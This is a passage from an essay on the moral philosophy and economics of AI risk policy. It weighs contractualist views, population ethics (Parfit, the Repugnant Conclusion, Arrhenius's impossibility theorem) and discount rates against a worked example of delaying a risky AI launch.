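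Heikkinen sides with Frick and judges by people's prospects, whereas Curran tests her argument from both perspectives. Heikkinen also discusses extinction, which Curran leaves out by assuming a future population of fixed size. If coming into existence benefits a person at all, the benefit is plausibly smaller than that of escaping extreme poverty. Humanity's survival would then produce a great many moderate benefits, as Lisa's foundation does. Heikkinen advises longtermists to argue directly against the restrictions on aggregation, because hardly any longtermist projects would satisfy them.

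To keep the verdict on Sarah plausible, Heikkinen stipulates in a footnote that the gift to MIRI has a higher expected value than the cash transfers, but not overwhelmingly higher. This concession is important because longtermists typically claim that the difference is overwhelming. If they are right, a view that also gives some weight to the total could support their conclusion.

Moreno begins from a stricter position, close to Taurek's, but gives priority to people with stronger claims. This view at first directs attention to the far future, because so many people may live then that the worst-off person of all time and the person we could benefit most are both likely to be among them. The low probability of reaching them changes the verdict.

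Moreno also separates shared from independent risks. Suppose someone can either reduce by 0.1 percentage points the chance that a ship sinks and kills all 1,000 people aboard, or reduce each of 1,000 patients' separate risks of death by the same amount. Either choice saves one life in expectation, but the chance of saving at least one person is 0.1% on the ship and about 63% among the patients. Moreno thinks both perspectives matter, and that AI alignment and extinction risks resemble the ship case. Her conclusion is milder than Curran's. She favours the near to medium term, perhaps the next few centuries, when many people will live and present actions still have a fair chance of helping them. She would also support work on extinction risks if it were likely enough to succeed.

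People now alive may still have strong claims to protection from AI. Curran says explicitly that her argument depends on how much the risk is reduced, not on how high it was to begin with. If AI puts every living person at a risk of several per cent, and a law could remove most of it, each person has a claim tens of thousands of times stronger than a citizen's in Arthur's case. A donor can hardly reduce the risk that much, but a large government might. Schmidt and Barrett likewise suggest that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

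A better moral standing for future people would not help them much against Curran's argument either. In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) argues that distant future people already have moral status as "expected persons". But even a person with full moral status, such as a citizen of Arthur's imaginary country, has only a weak claim to a one-in-two-million improvement.

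### Trouble for the ex ante view

The most familiar complaint about judging by prospects is that it favours victims we can identify over those we can't yet identify. Suppose a miner, Jones, is trapped underground and will die without an expensive rescue. For the same money, the company could cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 future miners from 3% to 1%, saving two lives in expectation. Frick would rescue Jones, because a claim to escape certain death is stronger than any one future miner's claim to a two-percentage-point cut in risk.

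He admits that this goes too far when 1,000 future miners are at risk and safety measures would save twenty of them in expectation. At some point, he says, other moral principles must also count, including concern for the total loss of life. Rüger considers this an ad hoc repair that defenders of the ex post view could also use. Rüger also doubts that the ex post view implies abandoning Jones in the original case, since the chance that the safety measures save at least two of the 100 miners is only about 60%.

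Rüger's own counterexample to the ex ante view involves a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of reinforced glass and one of ordinary glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants would survive with a disfigurement that lowers their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will say you should spare her. If instead the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, you should then let the person in the ordinary box die, although the only change is that you can't see who it is.

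Frick replies to such cases that the number of people affected may matter even if no one adds up their claims. When more hostages are behind reinforced glass, each hostage's own odds improve, and each of them, knowing no more than you do, would want you to make the same choice. Rüger objects that this still means sacrificing one person to spare many others a minor harm, which contractualists set out to avoid.

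Others have tried to change what counts as a risk. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of by what people know. That seems to protect the person behind ordinary glass, who is in full danger whether or not anyone can see her. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen keeps the ex post view but counts the risks people have to live under as well as the harms they suffer.

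A different problem arises when decisions are made one after another. Suppose 1,000 people will each lose an arm unless they have an operation, and each operation releases a germ with a separate 0.1% chance of killing each of the 1,000. (The numbers are invented.) A patient's claim to keep an arm is far stronger than anyone's claim to avoid a 0.1% risk of death, so a surgeon who compares prospects one pair at a time will approve the first operation and then every other one. By the end, everyone will have kept both arms but faced a 63% risk of death.

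The surgeon could judge the whole series as one policy and reject it as against everyone's interests, but only if someone has authority over the series. If a regulator approves AI systems one at a time, and each greatly benefits an identifiable group of patients while slightly raising everyone's risk, nobody may be able to refuse them as a package.

Governments would also find it hard to justify protecting people against large, unlikely disasters. Curran describes a city of ten million people below a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project could remove the danger, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, but it would use up the money needed to treat Donald, who will otherwise die of an illness. The reasoning in Arthur's case implies that the government should treat Donald, whichever perspective it takes. Most people would expect a government to fund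 the project instead, and Curran agrees that this implication is hard for contractualists to accept.

She can give these replies only from the ex post perspective. A government that protects many places against floods, eruptions and earthquakes can be nearly certain that the programme will save somebody, even if no single project is nearly certain to. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives when an earthquake comes, so the chance that they will help someone grows the longer they stand. She argues that work on far-future catastrophes changes the probabilities so little that no feasible number of projects would make it nearly certain that somebody is saved.

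She concedes that a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives should surely not be ruled out, yet on a strict contractualist view its beneficiaries' complaints are still weaker than Donald's. Useless projects could also be justified by being grouped with a successful programme. On this reasoning, AI rules aimed at recurring failures, such as faulty medical software, are easy to defend because over the years they will almost certainly save someone, while rules against a catastrophe that can happen only once are justified only if they substantially reduce its probability.

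In public health, this conflict between saving the greater number and helping the people most at risk is known as the prevention paradox, after the work of Geoffrey Rose. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that ex ante contractualism fits many of our judgments about such cases but may not fit them all, and doubts that it can provide a complete ethics of risk. Bognar, in *Trading off lives and livelihoods*, argues against using contractualism to decide on measures such as lockdowns, for which officials have traditionally relied on cost-benefit analysis.

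### The delay example, person by person

In the delay example, everyone has a 90% chance of surviving an immediate launch. If the launch is delayed by a year, each person's chance of surviving is 91% multiplied by their chance of living through that year. The death rates below are round, illustrative figures.

| | Risk of dying during the year | Survival if launched now | Survival if delayed | Change from waiting |
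|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 90% | 90.9% | +0.9 points |
| 85-year-old | 10% | 90% | 81.9% | −8.1 points |
| Patient certain to die within months | 100% | 90% | 0% | −90 points |

Nobody can gain more than one point by waiting, and many people would lose much more. Pairwise comparison of prospects therefore favours launching now, even though more people would gain by waiting. Someone who thinks dying at 20 is much worse than dying at 85 could give the young person's claim extra weight, but they would have to weight it nearly nine times as heavily to match the 85-year-old's. Weighting by age would not help if the competing claim came from a 20-year-old with a terminal illness.

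The same rule can favour launching even when the risk is high. Suppose an immediate launch has a probability p of killing everyone. By waiting a year, a patient who will die this year without a cure loses a 1 − p chance of survival, while a healthy person gains at most p. If there is even one such patient, pairwise comparison favours launching whenever p is below 50%, even if a year's work would eliminate the danger. Eight billion people would have to accept a 40% risk of death to give one patient a 60% chance of a cure. Frick's appeal to the total loss of life would presumably apply long before the risk got that high.

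What partial aggregation recommends depends on whether a one-point change in someone's chance of survival is relevant to a patient's 90-point loss. Harry must cross the road to help the choking child because his risk is tiny. If he had a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying, most people would probably call crossing heroic rather than a duty. By that test the claims of the young and healthy are relevant, and adding them up favours waiting, as the head count does. The claims excluded as irrelevant belong mainly to people whose own risk of death is only just low enough for waiting to help them, so leaving these claims out changes the total little. A partial aggregator with a stricter standard of relevance would launch.

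On the ex post view, there are strong complaints against waiting. If developers wait, tens of millions of people will almost certainly die of separate causes, and each of their complaints is discounted by only 10%, the chance that an immediate launch would have killed them anyway. The deaths from a failed launch would all happen together, and waiting makes them one percentage point less likely, so more than eight billion complaints against launching are each discounted by 99%. A strict pairwise comparison again favours launching.

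Under partial aggregation, the two considerations that agreed in Arthur's case now conflict. The change in risk is 20,000 times larger than the one his donation would make. A person may refuse to bear a risk that large for a stranger, which suggests that the eight billion complaints are relevant. But the developers could not tell the families of those who died waiting that the delay had probably saved others, because there is a 99% chance that it made no difference to whether the launch succeeded.

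Steuwer's proposal also raises the question of whether the 10% describes a real chance or only the developers' ignorance. If the first system already has a flaw that will make it kill everyone, the objective risk of launching it is close to 100% whatever odds its developers give, but they would have to decide without knowing that.

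## Do people who may never exist count?

Nearly all the people compared so far already exist or will exist whatever anyone decides. AI policy also affects people whose existence depends on the decision. Most policies replace one set of future people with another, perhaps of similar size, while a policy that leads to extinction leaves no later people. Theories of population ethics try to cover both kinds of choice, and in the delay example their counts differ by a billion expected lives.

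### Why different policies lead to different people

Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, compares three women. Ruth is pregnant, and her child will die at forty instead of eighty unless she takes a painless treatment. Any child Sarah conceives will die at forty, after a life well worth living. If Clare conceives now, her child will die at forty, but if she waits two months, she will conceive a different child who will live to eighty.

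Most people think that Ruth must take the treatment, that Sarah may have her child and that Clare ought to wait. Ruth's case is easy to explain, because refusing the treatment would be much worse for her child. Clare's case is harder to explain, because if she conceives now, her child gets forty good years, and that child would never exist if she waited. This is the non-identity problem. It is easy to miss because waiting would be better for "her child" in one sense, if the phrase means whichever child Clare has, just as "the person who would die without treatment" in Curran's pill example could mean Ann or Bob.

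Large policies raise the same problem, because most people would not exist if their parents' lives had gone slightly differently before they were conceived. Delaying a powerful AI system by a year would change which couples meet. Couples who would have met anyway would conceive at different times and have different children. These effects would spread, and after enough generations the population would consist of entirely different people than if the system had not been delayed.

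Suppose lax rules now let someone use AI to design a disease that kills thousands of people in the 2150s. Stricter rules would not have been better for the victims, who would never have been born under them. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome cannot be worse, nor an act wrong, if it is worse for nobody, so the victims' deaths give no reason against the lax rules. A woman who is now forty and will develop Alzheimer's disease can still object to a policy that delays her treatment, because she exists either way.

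### What is wrong with the lax rules?

Parfit thought such a policy clearly makes things worse. In his earlier work he proposed an impersonal principle: if the same number of people would exist in two outcomes, the one in which they have a lower quality of life is worse. Under this principle, it makes no moral difference whether the people who fare badly would otherwise have existed. The principle explains why Clare should wait and what is wrong with the lax rules, but it applies only when the number of people is the same. The most direct way to extend it is to prefer the greatest total of whatever makes life worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that this has troubling results of its own.

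Some philosophers appeal to rights instead. An act may violate someone's rights, or use her as a mere means, even if it is not worse for her overall. Parfit replies that Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. Since Sarah violates no rights, rights can't explain why Clare acts wrongly. Clare's mistake must have something to do with the other child she could have had.

This reply works well against claims to a right to a long or healthy life, but less well when later people are killed. Giving a child life does not entitle parents to kill it, and a government that lets a lethal technology spread might wrong the victims in a similar way. But appealing to rights helps little if lax rules only leave the people of the 2150s poorer, less educated or less free in minor ways than a different population would have been.

 

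David Boonin accepts the uncomfortable result that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for nobody. As Parfit reports, he grants that Clare's choice makes things go worse but denies that it is wrong, much as many people think it is permissible not to give a small sum that would save a distant child. He finds it harder to accept that a society may choose an energy policy that slightly raises its standard of living but kills tens of thousands of people centuries later. Still, he thinks every other solution is less plausible.

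Parfit answers that making things go much worse is wrong if an alternative would be worse for nobody, violate no rights and have no other moral flaw. This principle settles Clare's case if waiting would not be worse for her, but it does not settle whether to delay AI, because a delay would be worse for patients who die during it.

Parfit's own solution in 2017 was to widen the person-affecting idea. Suppose Sam could come into existence and suffer for fifty years. That life would be bad for him, even though, if he had never existed, there would have been no Sam to benefit. Parfit argued that if existence can be bad for a person without being worse for them than never existing, it can also be good for a person without being better for them. On his wide person-affecting principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even if they are different people. Having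 Clare's child is therefore in one way worse, because that child gains forty years from existing and the other child would have gained eighty.

The principle gives the right answer about Clare, but *Population Ethics*, the chapter on utilitarianism cited earlier, points out a problem. Once existence counts as a benefit, a person-affecting view may no longer differ from the total view.

A compromise, the two-tier view, gives some weight to the benefit of existing, but less than to benefits for people who would exist anyway. Parfit objects that it can go round in a circle. Imagine three outcomes:

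- Tom lives to 60 and Dick to 80.
- Tom lives to 80 and Harry to 60.
- Dick lives to 60 and Harry to 80.

Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and a different person never exists in each. In the first, Dick lives to 80 and Tom to 60. In the second, Tom lives to 80 and Harry to 60. In the third, Harry lives to 80 and Dick to 60. The second outcome is better than the first for Tom, the third is better than the second for Harry, and the first is better than the third for Dick. If gains to people who exist in both of the outcomes being compared count for more, each outcome is worse than one of the others. Parfit thought all three were equally good, since in each of them one person lives to 80 and another to 60.

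### Ways to value a population

In the formulas below, n is the number of people who ever live and Q is their average lifetime well-being. A life with zero well-being is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it.

- **Total view:** value = n × Q, the sum of everyone's well-being.
- **Average view:** value = Q.
- **Critical-level view:** value = n × (Q − c), where c is a positive level that a life must exceed to make the outcome better.
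- **Strict person-affecting view:** compare two outcomes by the gains and losses of people who exist in both, here simply added up.
- **Procreation asymmetry:** as on the strict view, but miserable extra lives make an outcome worse, while happy extra lives do not make it better.

The table applies them to five invented populations. The same 100 people exist in all five, and c is 2. The last two columns give the change from population A.

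| Population | Total | Average | Critical level | Strict person-affecting | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| B: A plus 100 people at 6 | 1,600 | 8 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| C: A plus 100 people at 1 | 1,100 | 5.5 | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| D: A plus 10 people at −5 | 950 | 8.6 | 730 | 0 | −50 |
| E: the original 100 at 11 | 1,100 | 11 | 900 | +100 | +100 |

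The total view ranks B first because it contains many more good lives. The average view and both person-affecting views rank E higher, in which fewer people live slightly better lives.

A weakness of the average and critical-level views is that both rank population D, with ten additional miserable people, above population C, with a hundred additional people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius (2000) calls this the Sadistic Conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*. Compromise theories, which behave like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones, can also imply it. In one of Arrhenius's examples, which starts from a world containing one person at 100, such a theory ranks adding one person at −1 above adding two people at +1.

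The average view also has the stranger implication that if the only person in existence were in terrible agony, adding a million people in very slightly milder agony would improve the world, because it would raise average wellbeing.

The strict person-affecting view gives no reason to prefer A to D, because nobody who exists in both is worse off in D. The asymmetry fixes this. Many people find it natural, and the philosopher Jan Narveson gave it a well-known slogan: we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. One defence of it is that a miserable person can complain about having been created, while someone who would have been happy but was never created cannot complain. Parfit grants that this has moral force but replies that morality is about more than avoiding complaints, because people with good lives can have reason to be grateful for them.

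The simple asymmetry also has trouble with mixed populations. In a world where almost everyone flourishes, a few people might have a rare disease that makes their lives not worth living. The simple asymmetry counts those lives against the world but gives the good lives no weight, so it implies that an empty world would be better.

### From small additions to the Repugnant Conclusion

The total view's best-known difficulty is that it implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that, for any large population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The conclusion follows directly from adding up well-being, but Parfit's mere addition paradox also leads to it without assuming the total view.

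Suppose a billion people live at welfare level 100. Adding another billion at level 50, without affecting the first, does not seem to make things worse, because the added lives are well worth living. Moving all two billion people to level 80 then looks like an improvement, because the total rises, the average rises from 75 to 80, and everyone is equally well off. Two billion people at 80 therefore seem better than a billion at 100.

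The same steps lead from two billion people at 80 to four billion at 64, and so on. After 21 rounds there are about 2.1 quadrillion people at a level just below 1. Each round looked acceptable, but in the final world everyone's life is barely worth living.

The theories reject this chain of reasoning at different points. The average view rejects the first addition because it lowers average welfare from 100 to 75. With c at 2, the critical-level view accepts the early rounds but rejects further additions once the added people's welfare would fall below 2. The strict person-affecting view produces a circular ranking. On this view, adding people makes no difference, and the move to equality is an improvement because the added people gain 30 each while the original people lose 20. But the result ranks below the starting point because the original people are worse off.

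Another way to block the chain of comparisons is to adopt a critical-range view. On this view, adding lives whose quality falls between neutral and clearly worthwhile makes an outcome neither better, worse nor equally good. If such additions leave two worlds impossible to rank, the chain fails. But the view then cannot rank the first world, with its excellent lives, above the last.

Parfit eventually suggested that both the total benefit and the benefit to each person matter. A population of 100 billion people at well-being level 1 has 100 times as much total well-being as a million people at level 1,000, but each person has only a thousandth as much. Parfit thought the loss per person could matter more than the larger total. He admitted that this view would not block every argument for the Repugnant Conclusion.

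Others accept the Repugnant Conclusion. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) argues that opposition to it rests on an intuition that several biases may distort. For instance, people are bad at imagining very large numbers and may picture a life barely worth living as a bad one. This warning is reasonable for cases involving quadrillions of people, but it helps less with a variant that Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, a billion people at welfare −100 together with 300 billion at 1 are better than a billion people at 100. People can be troubled by the billion lives of torment without misjudging large numbers.

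### What the impossibility theorems show

It would be convenient if some cleverer formula avoided all these results. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved that no ranking of populations satisfies all five of the following conditions, given here in rough form:

1. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better.
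2. Giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely worthwhile ones matters at least as much as a slight gain for one other person.
3. It is at least as good for everyone to share one level as for one person to be slightly above it and enough others to be below it.
4. Some number of sufficiently miserable lives is no better to add than any number of lives worth living.
5. Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely worthwhile ones.

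The total view violates the fifth condition, because it implies that enough barely worthwhile lives outweigh the terrible ones. The average and critical-level views violate the fourth. The strict person-affecting view violates the first when the two populations consist of different people.

Better measurement of well-being would not avoid the theorem, since the proof holds even if we know everything about how well off people are. Giving up transitivity, as some philosophers propose, does not help much either. Arrhenius argues that the theorem can be restated in terms of what people ought to do, and that there would then be a situation in which every available act is wrong.

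The proof assumes that a finite series of slight differences connects any two levels of well-being. Someone who thinks no such series connects the best lives to lesser ones may therefore avoid its conclusion, much as a critic of Norcross might reject the step in his chain from death to the next lesser harm. But policies usually change only the probabilities of different lives, and it is hard to believe that a tiny chance of one superb life outweighs any number of merely good ones.

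Twenty-nine philosophers, economists and other researchers agreed in a 2021 joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues), that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They did not endorse the conclusion or the total view, and their reasons differed. Some distrust the intuition that the conclusion is unacceptable, some think the competing theories may agree in every realistic choice, and others doubt that the idea of "a life worth living" is clear enough to test a theory.

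Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the statement offered little new argument and relied on its signatories' standing. Spears (2021), one of its authors, replied that it takes a substantive position and that such collaborations have a long history in the field. The statement is evidence that specialists disagree about the Repugnant Conclusion, but its signatures cannot show which of Arrhenius's conditions to give up.

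### What would be bad about extinction

Parfit imagined that everyone now alive could live for a thousand years by becoming unable to have children. If everyone chose this, human history would end without anyone dying early. On the strict person-affecting view, this would be in no way worse than history continuing. Parfit thought it would very probably be much worse, given what later generations could achieve.

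An AI catastrophe differs from this case because it would kill people. Those deaths can count as bad on every view discussed here, and they may be reason enough to take the risk seriously. The views differ on the further loss of everyone who would have lived later. On the total view, that loss could be enormous. The same is true on the critical-level view if later lives would be above c, but if they would be below c, extinction prevents something bad. Under the asymmetry, the happy lives that extinction prevents carry no weight, while preventing miserable lives counts in favour of extinction.

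On the average view, the value of adding future lives depends partly on people and animals whom nobody can now affect. If p individuals have already lived, and n more would live at a level w higher than the earlier average, their lives raise the overall average by w × n / (n + p). When p is much larger than n, doubling the number of later people almost doubles the gain, so the average view compares larger and smaller futures much as the total view does. When p is small, additional people soon make little difference to the average.

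The size of p depends on who counts. About 100 billion humans have lived, but animals with nervous systems have existed for hundreds of millions of years in far greater numbers, and distant civilisations may exist too. Humanity's survival could raise the average if those others have mostly had poor lives, but would lower it if a distant civilisation is large and much happier than humans will ever be. A common objection to the average view is that it seems odd that an astronomer's discovery could make preventing human extinction less important.

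### The delay example with later generations

Suppose that 100 billion more people will live if humanity survives the launch, whether the launch happens now or in a year. This number is modest compared with those longtermists use, and it excludes digital minds. Suppose also, using invented levels, that later people live at level 10, that surviving the launch adds 10 to the life of someone now alive, and that the 108 billion people who have lived or are alive now would otherwise average 4.

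Waiting lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which adds a billion expected later lives. The table shows what those lives contribute to the case for waiting.

| View | Contribution of later people |
|---|---|
| Total | +10 billion units of well-being |
| Critical level, with c at 2 | +8 billion units |
| Average | about +0.03 to the expected average |
| Strict person-affecting | none |
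| Asymmetry | none, if no later lives are miserable |

The 26 million additional expected survivors among people now alive are worth about 260 million units, so on the total view, later people together matter nearly forty times as much as the survivors. The risk reduction needed to justify the delay falls from 0.69 percentage points, when only people now alive count, to about 0.05. Mistakes also become more serious. A badly run pause that raised the risk by 0.1 percentage points would reduce the expected number of later lives by 100 million, which is more than the number of people who die during the year.

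On the strict person-affecting view, the 100 billion people who may never exist don't affect the choice between waiting and launching. Someone who adds up the interests of people now alive still favours waiting, because it leads to 26 million more expected survivors. Someone who compares those people's prospects in pairs still favours launching.

The other answers depend heavily on the assumed levels. If later people lived at level 1, their existence would be a loss of a billion units on the critical-level view. Launching now would then be better, because it raises the chance of extinction and so makes those lives less likely. On the average view, later people would count against waiting if everyone else averaged 12 instead of 4. Under the asymmetry, the case for waiting would disappear if more than about 2.6% of later lives were miserable, assuming each miserable life is as bad as surviving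 the launch is good for someone now alive.

Accepting the total view's ranking does not settle what a government should do. Parfit imagines Jack, who is seventy and about to die. We can give him one more year, or ensure that a future person who lives to eighty is born instead of a different person who lives to sixty. Parfit thinks the second outcome is better, but finds it fairly plausible that we ought to help Jack. An official could agree that waiting is better by a billion expected lives and still think she owes the cure to patients who are dying now. Parfit worries that each generation could reason this way, favouring its own members at a greater cost to later people, until together they had wrecked the Earth.

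## Should benefits count for less because they come later?

In the delay example, the billion expected later lives counted in full, although some of those people would be born centuries from now. A government applying its ordinary public spending rules would give most of them much less weight. Those rules include a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit's value falls for each year of waiting. At 3.5% a year, a £100 benefit is worth about £97 today if it comes next year and £36 if it comes in thirty years.

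Because discounting compounds, small differences in the rate have large effects over long periods. The table shows the present value of saving a million lives at a later date, with each rate held constant.

| Annual rate | In 50 years | In 100 years | In 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 951,000 | 905,000 | 819,000 |
| 1.5% | 475,000 | 226,000 | 51,000 |
| 3.5% | 179,000 | 32,000 | 1,000 |

Someone who applied 3.5% to lives would be indifferent between saving about 1,000 people now and saving a million people in 200 years.

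People discount future benefits for three main reasons. They may give well-being less weight simply because it comes later, which is called pure time preference. They may expect later people to be richer, so that an extra pound will do them less good. Or they may doubt that anyone will be there to benefit. Only pure time preference means counting a later person's well-being as less important than the same well-being today. Analysts adjust for inflation separately, before they discount.

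### The Ramsey formula

In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, published a theory of how much a nation should save. Economists derive their standard formula for the discount rate from it:

discount rate = δ + μ × g

- **δ (delta)** is the rate of pure time preference.
- **μ (mu)** is the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how quickly an additional pound loses its value to people as they get richer. If μ is 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. If μ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.
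- **g** is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance issued to British officials that February, sets δ at 0.5%, μ at 1 and g at 2%. If people are 2% richer next year, an extra pound will do them about 2% less good, and pure time preference (δ) reduces its value by another 0.5%. A project that costs £1 today must therefore produce about £1.025 next year to break even.

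The formula applies to consumption, meaning the goods and services that people use. It includes the term μ × g because well-being rises more slowly than consumption. An analyst who measures a benefit directly in well-being needs only δ.

Economists disagree about whether to choose these values on ethical grounds or infer them from behaviour, and estimates from behaviour vary widely. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite an analysis of many experiments in which adults discounted at about 33% a year on average, while models of whole economies typically use about 5%. Most such evidence also concerns people's plans for their own money or health. A person may discount her own later years, as Bostrom allows in his timing models, but that does not obviously entitle her to discount someone else's life.

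### Is a later life worth less?

Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen developed the case against it in 1992. They argued that a death doesn't matter less because it happens far from the person who caused it, and that distance in time is no better a reason to discount it. They asked readers to imagine dying of cancer at twenty-one because Cleopatra had once wanted more dessert. At a positive discount rate, two thousand years of discounting could make her dessert count for more than the death.

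At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, roughly seven deaths from the engineered disease of the 2150s would count as much as one death today, although the victims would suffer just as much. Schmidt and Barrett report that most philosophers reject pure time preference for well-being, and they think any such rate should at least be small.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has defended a small discount rate by appealing to partiality. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, and people alive today may similarly have reason to care more about the next few generations than about remote ones. These reasons depend on who is acting (they are "agent-relative"), so someone with no ties to any generation would have no such reason to prefer one century to another.

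Parfit objected that special ties do not excuse grave harm. A mother may pay for her own child's schooling instead of a stranger's, but she may not poison the stranger's water to save money for the fees. Partiality is therefore a better reason for a government to spend on today's patients than to let a company endanger people in the next century. It also justifies only a modest discount rate, which Schmidt and Barrett consider too low to threaten longtermism.

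Many economists also worry that without pure time preference, each generation would have to save far too much. If investments always return 4% a year and all growth comes from saving, the growth rate, g, is the share of income saved multiplied by the return. When δ is zero, the best plan makes the return equal to μ × g, so society should save a share of 1/μ. That is all its income if μ is 1, 80% if μ is 1.25 and half if μ is 2.

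Few people would accept a duty to save so much, but a little pure time preference hardly reduces it. With μ at 1.25, raising δ from zero to 0.5% lowers the required saving only from 80% to 70%. The assumptions also exaggerate the problem, because new technology makes later people richer even if their ancestors save little. Cowen and Parfit thought that if morality limits how much one generation must sacrifice, we should state that limit directly. A discount rate would also reduce the weight given to harms that the present generation inflicts on later people, even though those harms are unrelated to excessive saving.

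The choice of discount rate makes a large difference in the delay example. Suppose that the 100 billion later people would be born over a thousand years, at 100 million a year, and that a planner discounts each of their lives from the date of birth but counts the benefit to people now alive in full.

| Discount rate for later lives | Later lives gained by waiting, after discounting | Cut in risk needed to justify the wait |
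|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 million | 0.05 points |
| 0.1% | 632 million | 0.08 points |
| 1.5% | 67 million | 0.38 points |
| 3.5% | 29 million | 0.51 points |

Even at a discount rate of 3.5%, people born later add slightly more to the case for waiting than the 26 million additional expected survivors among people now alive. About 97% of that contribution comes from people born within the next hundred years. A planner who uses this rate can therefore ignore the distant future almost entirely, but not the grandchildren of people now alive.

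### What faster growth would change

If AI raised growth to 10% a year and μ were 2, the Ramsey formula would give a discount rate of about 20% (21% with yearly compounding) before adding any pure time preference. After thirty years, people would consume over seventeen times as much as today, and an extra pound would be worth about as much as a third of a penny now. People today would have little reason to give up consumption so that their much richer descendants could have even more.

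However, an additional year of life does not lose value as incomes rise, which is the reason HM Treasury gave in its February guidance for leaving growth out of the discount rate for health and life. An analyst who discounted lives at 20% would treat about 237 deaths thirty years from now as no worse than one death today.

An average can also hide large differences in who gets richer. If AI doubled profits while a displaced worker's consumption fell by 1% a year, the formula would give a discount rate of −0.75% for her alone, with μ at 1.25 and δ at 0.5%. This means a pound would be worth more to her later than now. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the Treasury, asked officials to consider whether to use average or median consumption as the reference point when they give extra weight to benefits for poorer people.

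Nobody knows whether such a boom will come. Many of the people Freeman and Groom surveyed expected growth to fall instead, from 1.5% to 1% a year over the next century. This uncertainty is a reason to use lower discount rates for later benefits. At a rate of 2%, a pound in fifty years is worth about 37 pence today, and at 20% it is worth almost nothing. If the two rates are equally likely to be right, its expected value is about 19 pence. A single rate of 3.4%, far below the 11% average of the two, would give the same value. The 2% rate dominates the result because it applies if growth is slow, when later people would need the money more.

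The formula also takes growth as given, which is reasonable when evaluating a bridge but less so when deciding how fast to develop AI. Freeman and Groom advise against applying standard rates to "transformational" projects, some of which may change the economy's growth rate. They recommend estimating the effects on people's welfare directly, and they think that options analysis, which puts a value on keeping choices open, deals better with irreversible outcomes such as extinction.

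### The chance that nobody will be there

A benefit in 200 years is worth nothing if humanity has died out by then. Someone with no pure time preference can therefore still multiply the benefit's value by the probability that people survive to receive it. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, this works like a discount rate. Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1% a year for this reason in his 2006 review of the economics of climate change, which implies nearly a one-in-ten chance of extinction within a century. Schmidt and Barrett report that Cowen thinks the yearly risk is high enough that we should mainly consider people in the next few thousand years.

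A constant discount rate suits recurring dangers, such as asteroid impacts, but not a single launch of superintelligence. A launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone reduces the expected value of all later benefits by 10%, whether they would come ten years later or a thousand. The delay example already includes that risk in its probabilities, so discounting for it as well would count it twice.

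Growiec and Prettner studied how this kind of risk affects people's patience. In their model, each person has a chance m of dying in each period, regardless of age, and humanity has a separate chance M of going extinct. They leave out all other reasons for discounting and calculate how much weight someone would give to the next period compared with this one.

A selfish person gives a later benefit a weight of (1 − M)(1 − m), because to enjoy it she must escape both the risk that everybody dies, M, and her own separate risk of death, m. Someone who cares equally about everyone in her family line uses (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b), where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, this simplifies to 1 − M, because even if she dies, a descendant will be there to enjoy the benefit unless everybody dies. Growiec and Prettner find the same long-run weight for a planner who adds up the welfare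 of the whole population. They also consider a "selfish gene" perspective, in which births only partly make up for deaths, since a child carries about half of each parent's genome.

The illustrative figures below assume that the population is stable, that each person has a 1% chance of dying each year and, for the genetic perspective, that births offset half the effect of deaths.

| Perspective | Discount rate if extinction risk is 0.1% a year | Discount rate if it is 1% a year |
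|---|---|---|
| Selfish individual | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Genetic lineage | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Family line or whole population | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Having children protects a family line against the death of any one member, but not against extinction. If the head of a family learned that the yearly extinction risk was 1% rather than 0.1%, a benefit fifty years away would be worth over a third less to her. Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging the risk makes people less willing to invest for the long term, including in preventing extinction, and so makes extinction more likely. They suggest this helps explain why governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes.

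Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believed that a particular measure would work, they could approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. Examples include certain kinds of safety research and a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities.

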